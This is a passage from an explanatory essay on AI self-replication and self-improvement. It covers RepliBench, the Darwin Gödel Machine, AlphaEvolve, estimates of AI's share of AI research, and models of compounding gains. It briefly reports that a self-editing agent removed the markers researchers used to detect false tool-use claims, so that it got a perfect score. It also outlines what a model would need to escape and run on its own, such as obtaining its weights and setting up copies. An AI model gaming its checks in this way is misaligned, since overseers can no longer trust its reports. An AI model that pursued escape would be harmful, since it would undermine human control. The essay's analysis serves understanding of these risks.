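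To keep running without its owners' help, an AI system would need access to its own weights, a computer with enough memory and specialised chips, and a way to pay for that computer or use it without paying. It would also need people to supply electricity, replace broken hardware and not switch it off.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to copy itself. They cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running. When one success in ten attempts counted as a pass, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.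 In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, but that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

RepliBench tests the stages of self-replication separately, often with simulated services and simple security. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to complete them all while defenders responded. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. Real defences can be weaker than expected, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but breaking into a server is much easier than keeping a large model running on it unnoticed.

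### Agents that edit their own code

A machine that only copies itself does not improve. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would make it more useful. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared, and one well-known descendant uses tests instead of proofs.

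Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe that system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It improves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and an ordinary program that tells the model what to do and gives it tools for editing files and running commands. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
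2. A language model reads records of how the parent handled its test tasks and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own program to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it works and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later change may build on it. In Avida, too, some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they appeared.

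After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reported these figures themselves. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing one.

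Von Neumann expected changes to the constructor to leave the offspring sterile. Here every change is to the program that makes the next agent, and some offspring are sterile because they can no longer edit code. The rest can still reproduce because a language model proposes sensible changes, which random mutation rarely produces.

People chose the language model, the tests, and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and the agents could not change them. The agents could therefore make better use of the language model but could not improve it. They could also exploit the tests. One experiment aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

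The system is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming is also good at producing better agents, which is not necessarily true. Suppose agent X scores 40 and its best descendants reach 42, while agent Y scores 35 and its best descendants reach 50. Choosing by score favours X, although Y is the better ancestor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents partly by how their descendants perform. In another successor, Hyperagents (2026), the agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, so the designers determine less of the process.

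### Programs that evolve algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs for particular problems but does not rewrite itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model produces variants of some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator scores them. The scores determine which programs the model varies next. This resembles Ashby's chess machine, except that the variation comes from a model trained on a great deal of human code.

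Google DeepMind reported several results:

- AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs.
- It found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average.
- It made one calculation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

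Mathematicians can check the multiplication method for themselves, but the other two figures come from Google's own measurements.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini as its language model, so it slightly sped up the making of its own successor when it cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size.

People write the problem statement, the program that AlphaEvolve starts from, and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only by looking at the results.

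Other groups have since adapted the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an openly available system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 test problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers applied AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data. In that work too, a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

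### How much of AI research AI does

These systems automate small parts of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the estimate's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

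Anthropic rated 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and no area had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key measurements.

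The 26 per cent figure measures who does the work, but not how much faster it goes. A task can move from AL3 to AL4 without taking any less time. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

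The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day had risen about eightfold since 2024, but coding is only part of research. If coding takes up 40 per cent of research time and becomes eight times as fast, research still takes 65 per cent as long as before, which makes it only about 1.5 times as fast. More code also takes longer to check, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

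In a survey reported with the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate, putting their own productivity gain at about four times. Such answers are unreliable. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic's earlier use of survey evidence, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

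OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, not useful work, so a day spent on a failed task counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

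OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided which systems to scale up or release.

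Researchers outside the companies have little to check these figures against. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data are mainly test scores, which may not reflect how much work AI has taken over in practice. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

### Whether the gains compound

For improvement to sustain itself, each round's gain must lead to a gain at least as large in the next round. Suppose we measure capability in points, each of which stands for the same percentage improvement, and every gain leads to a gain r times as large in the next round. The table starts with a gain of 10 points:

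| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in round 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain in round 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Gain in round 3 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Gain in round 4 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| Gain in round 5 | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Total after 10 rounds | 260 | 24.8 |
| Total in the long run | No limit | 25 |

In both columns, each machine designs a better one, as in step 4 of Good's argument, but only the first column shows anything like an explosion.

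The second column describes a process left to itself. If people add another 10 points in every round through their own research and more chips, the total gain per round rises and levels off near 25 points. Progress is then fast and AI accounts for more than half of it, but it would die out if people stopped contributing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also argues that fast progress does not show that the feedback sustains itself.

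Burtsev splits r into three parts, r = χa/σ. Here a is how much each point of capability would raise research productivity without delays, χ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, review and other delays, and σ is how much harder each point makes further progress. If a is 0.3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, then r is 1.5 and successive gains grow. If the easier discoveries then run out and σ doubles to 0.2, r falls to 0.75 and gains shrink, so self-sustaining progress can end.

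In this model, spending more on research speeds everything up but does not change r, whereas sharing results does. Suppose two companies each have an r of 0.7 on their own, but each company's gains also lead to gains half as large at the other. If both gain 10 points, each gains 7 points in the next round from its own work and 5 from the other's, for a total of 12. Together they have an r of 1.2, although neither could sustain the process alone.

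Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put real numbers into a similar condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They multiplied three quantities, and progress sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

- The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so they took this to be 1.
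- Another is how many index points better algorithms add. If the efficiency of algorithms rises by a factor of about 2.7, the index goes up by 6.5 points.
- The last, x, is how much one more index point increases research effort.

The condition is therefore 1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x must be more than about 0.15. This means each point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. The researchers thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high.

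This estimate could be too high because it treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in all research effort, although research also needs computing power for experiments. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. The estimate could also be too low for recent models because it is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the rate over those points was 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the rate to be rising, so measuring it again for each new model would be more informative than the average.

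The main reason to expect diminishing gains is that research usually gets harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. After several researchers observed that AI agents take only the low-hanging fruit, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compared an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples.

METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with each 1 per cent gain taking an estimated 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and the models made only small improvements. But people also found the program hard to improve by then, and small gains can add up to a large one, as they did over the 82 steps.

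Bottlenecks can also stop a series of improvements. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's use of computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, so it may become much better at optimising code without getting better at choosing research directions. An extra machine that writes code also adds little if there are no spare chips to test the code on.

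People who expect compounding gains can reply that these obstacles may not be permanent. AI may learn to do the parts of research that now slow progress, and companies can use the income from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the evidence for each bottleneck less than overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. At an expert workshop in July 2025, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some participants took such scenarios seriously, while others saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

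Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because he gave no reason to think that r is at least 1. On the available figures, r seems to be below 1 at present, but those figures come from a survey that nobody considers reliable.

### Constructor, copier, control and description

We can now compare the making of AI systems with von Neumann's scheme. Copying a model and producing a successor match it in different ways:

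| Von Neumann's scheme | Copying a model | Producing a successor |
|---|---|---|
| φ, the description | The file of weights and the software that runs it | The training code, data and settings |
| A, the constructor | An existing computer that loads the file | An existing data centre that carries out the training |
| B, the copier | A command that copies files | The same command, applied to code and data |
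| C, the control unit | Software that starts the copies, and the people who run it | Researchers and managers, with growing help from agents |

The comparison with von Neumann's automaton works best for the description, which corresponds to the training code. An agent can read and edit this code as text, and the data centre runs the same text as instructions. An edit can carry over to every later model. The successor also gets abilities that nobody wrote into the code, because its weights come from training. In this respect the code is closer to von Neumann's idea of a gene than to his φ.

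The comparison fails for the constructor. Von Neumann's machine can build another constructor because φ(A+B+C) describes A, but the training code does not describe how to make a chip or a power station. AI systems are far from closure in the engineers' sense, because they make none of the physical parts they depend on. AlphaEvolve has contributed a small improvement to a circuit in one of Google's chips, but people and factories still have to make the chip, build the data centre and supply it with power.

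C is changing fastest. Researchers used to decide on every experiment and write the code for it. Now they increasingly give an agent a general instruction and check what it does. An AI system that took over all of this work could produce successors without human researchers for as long as the existing data centres lasted, but it would still need people and factories to replace those data centres.
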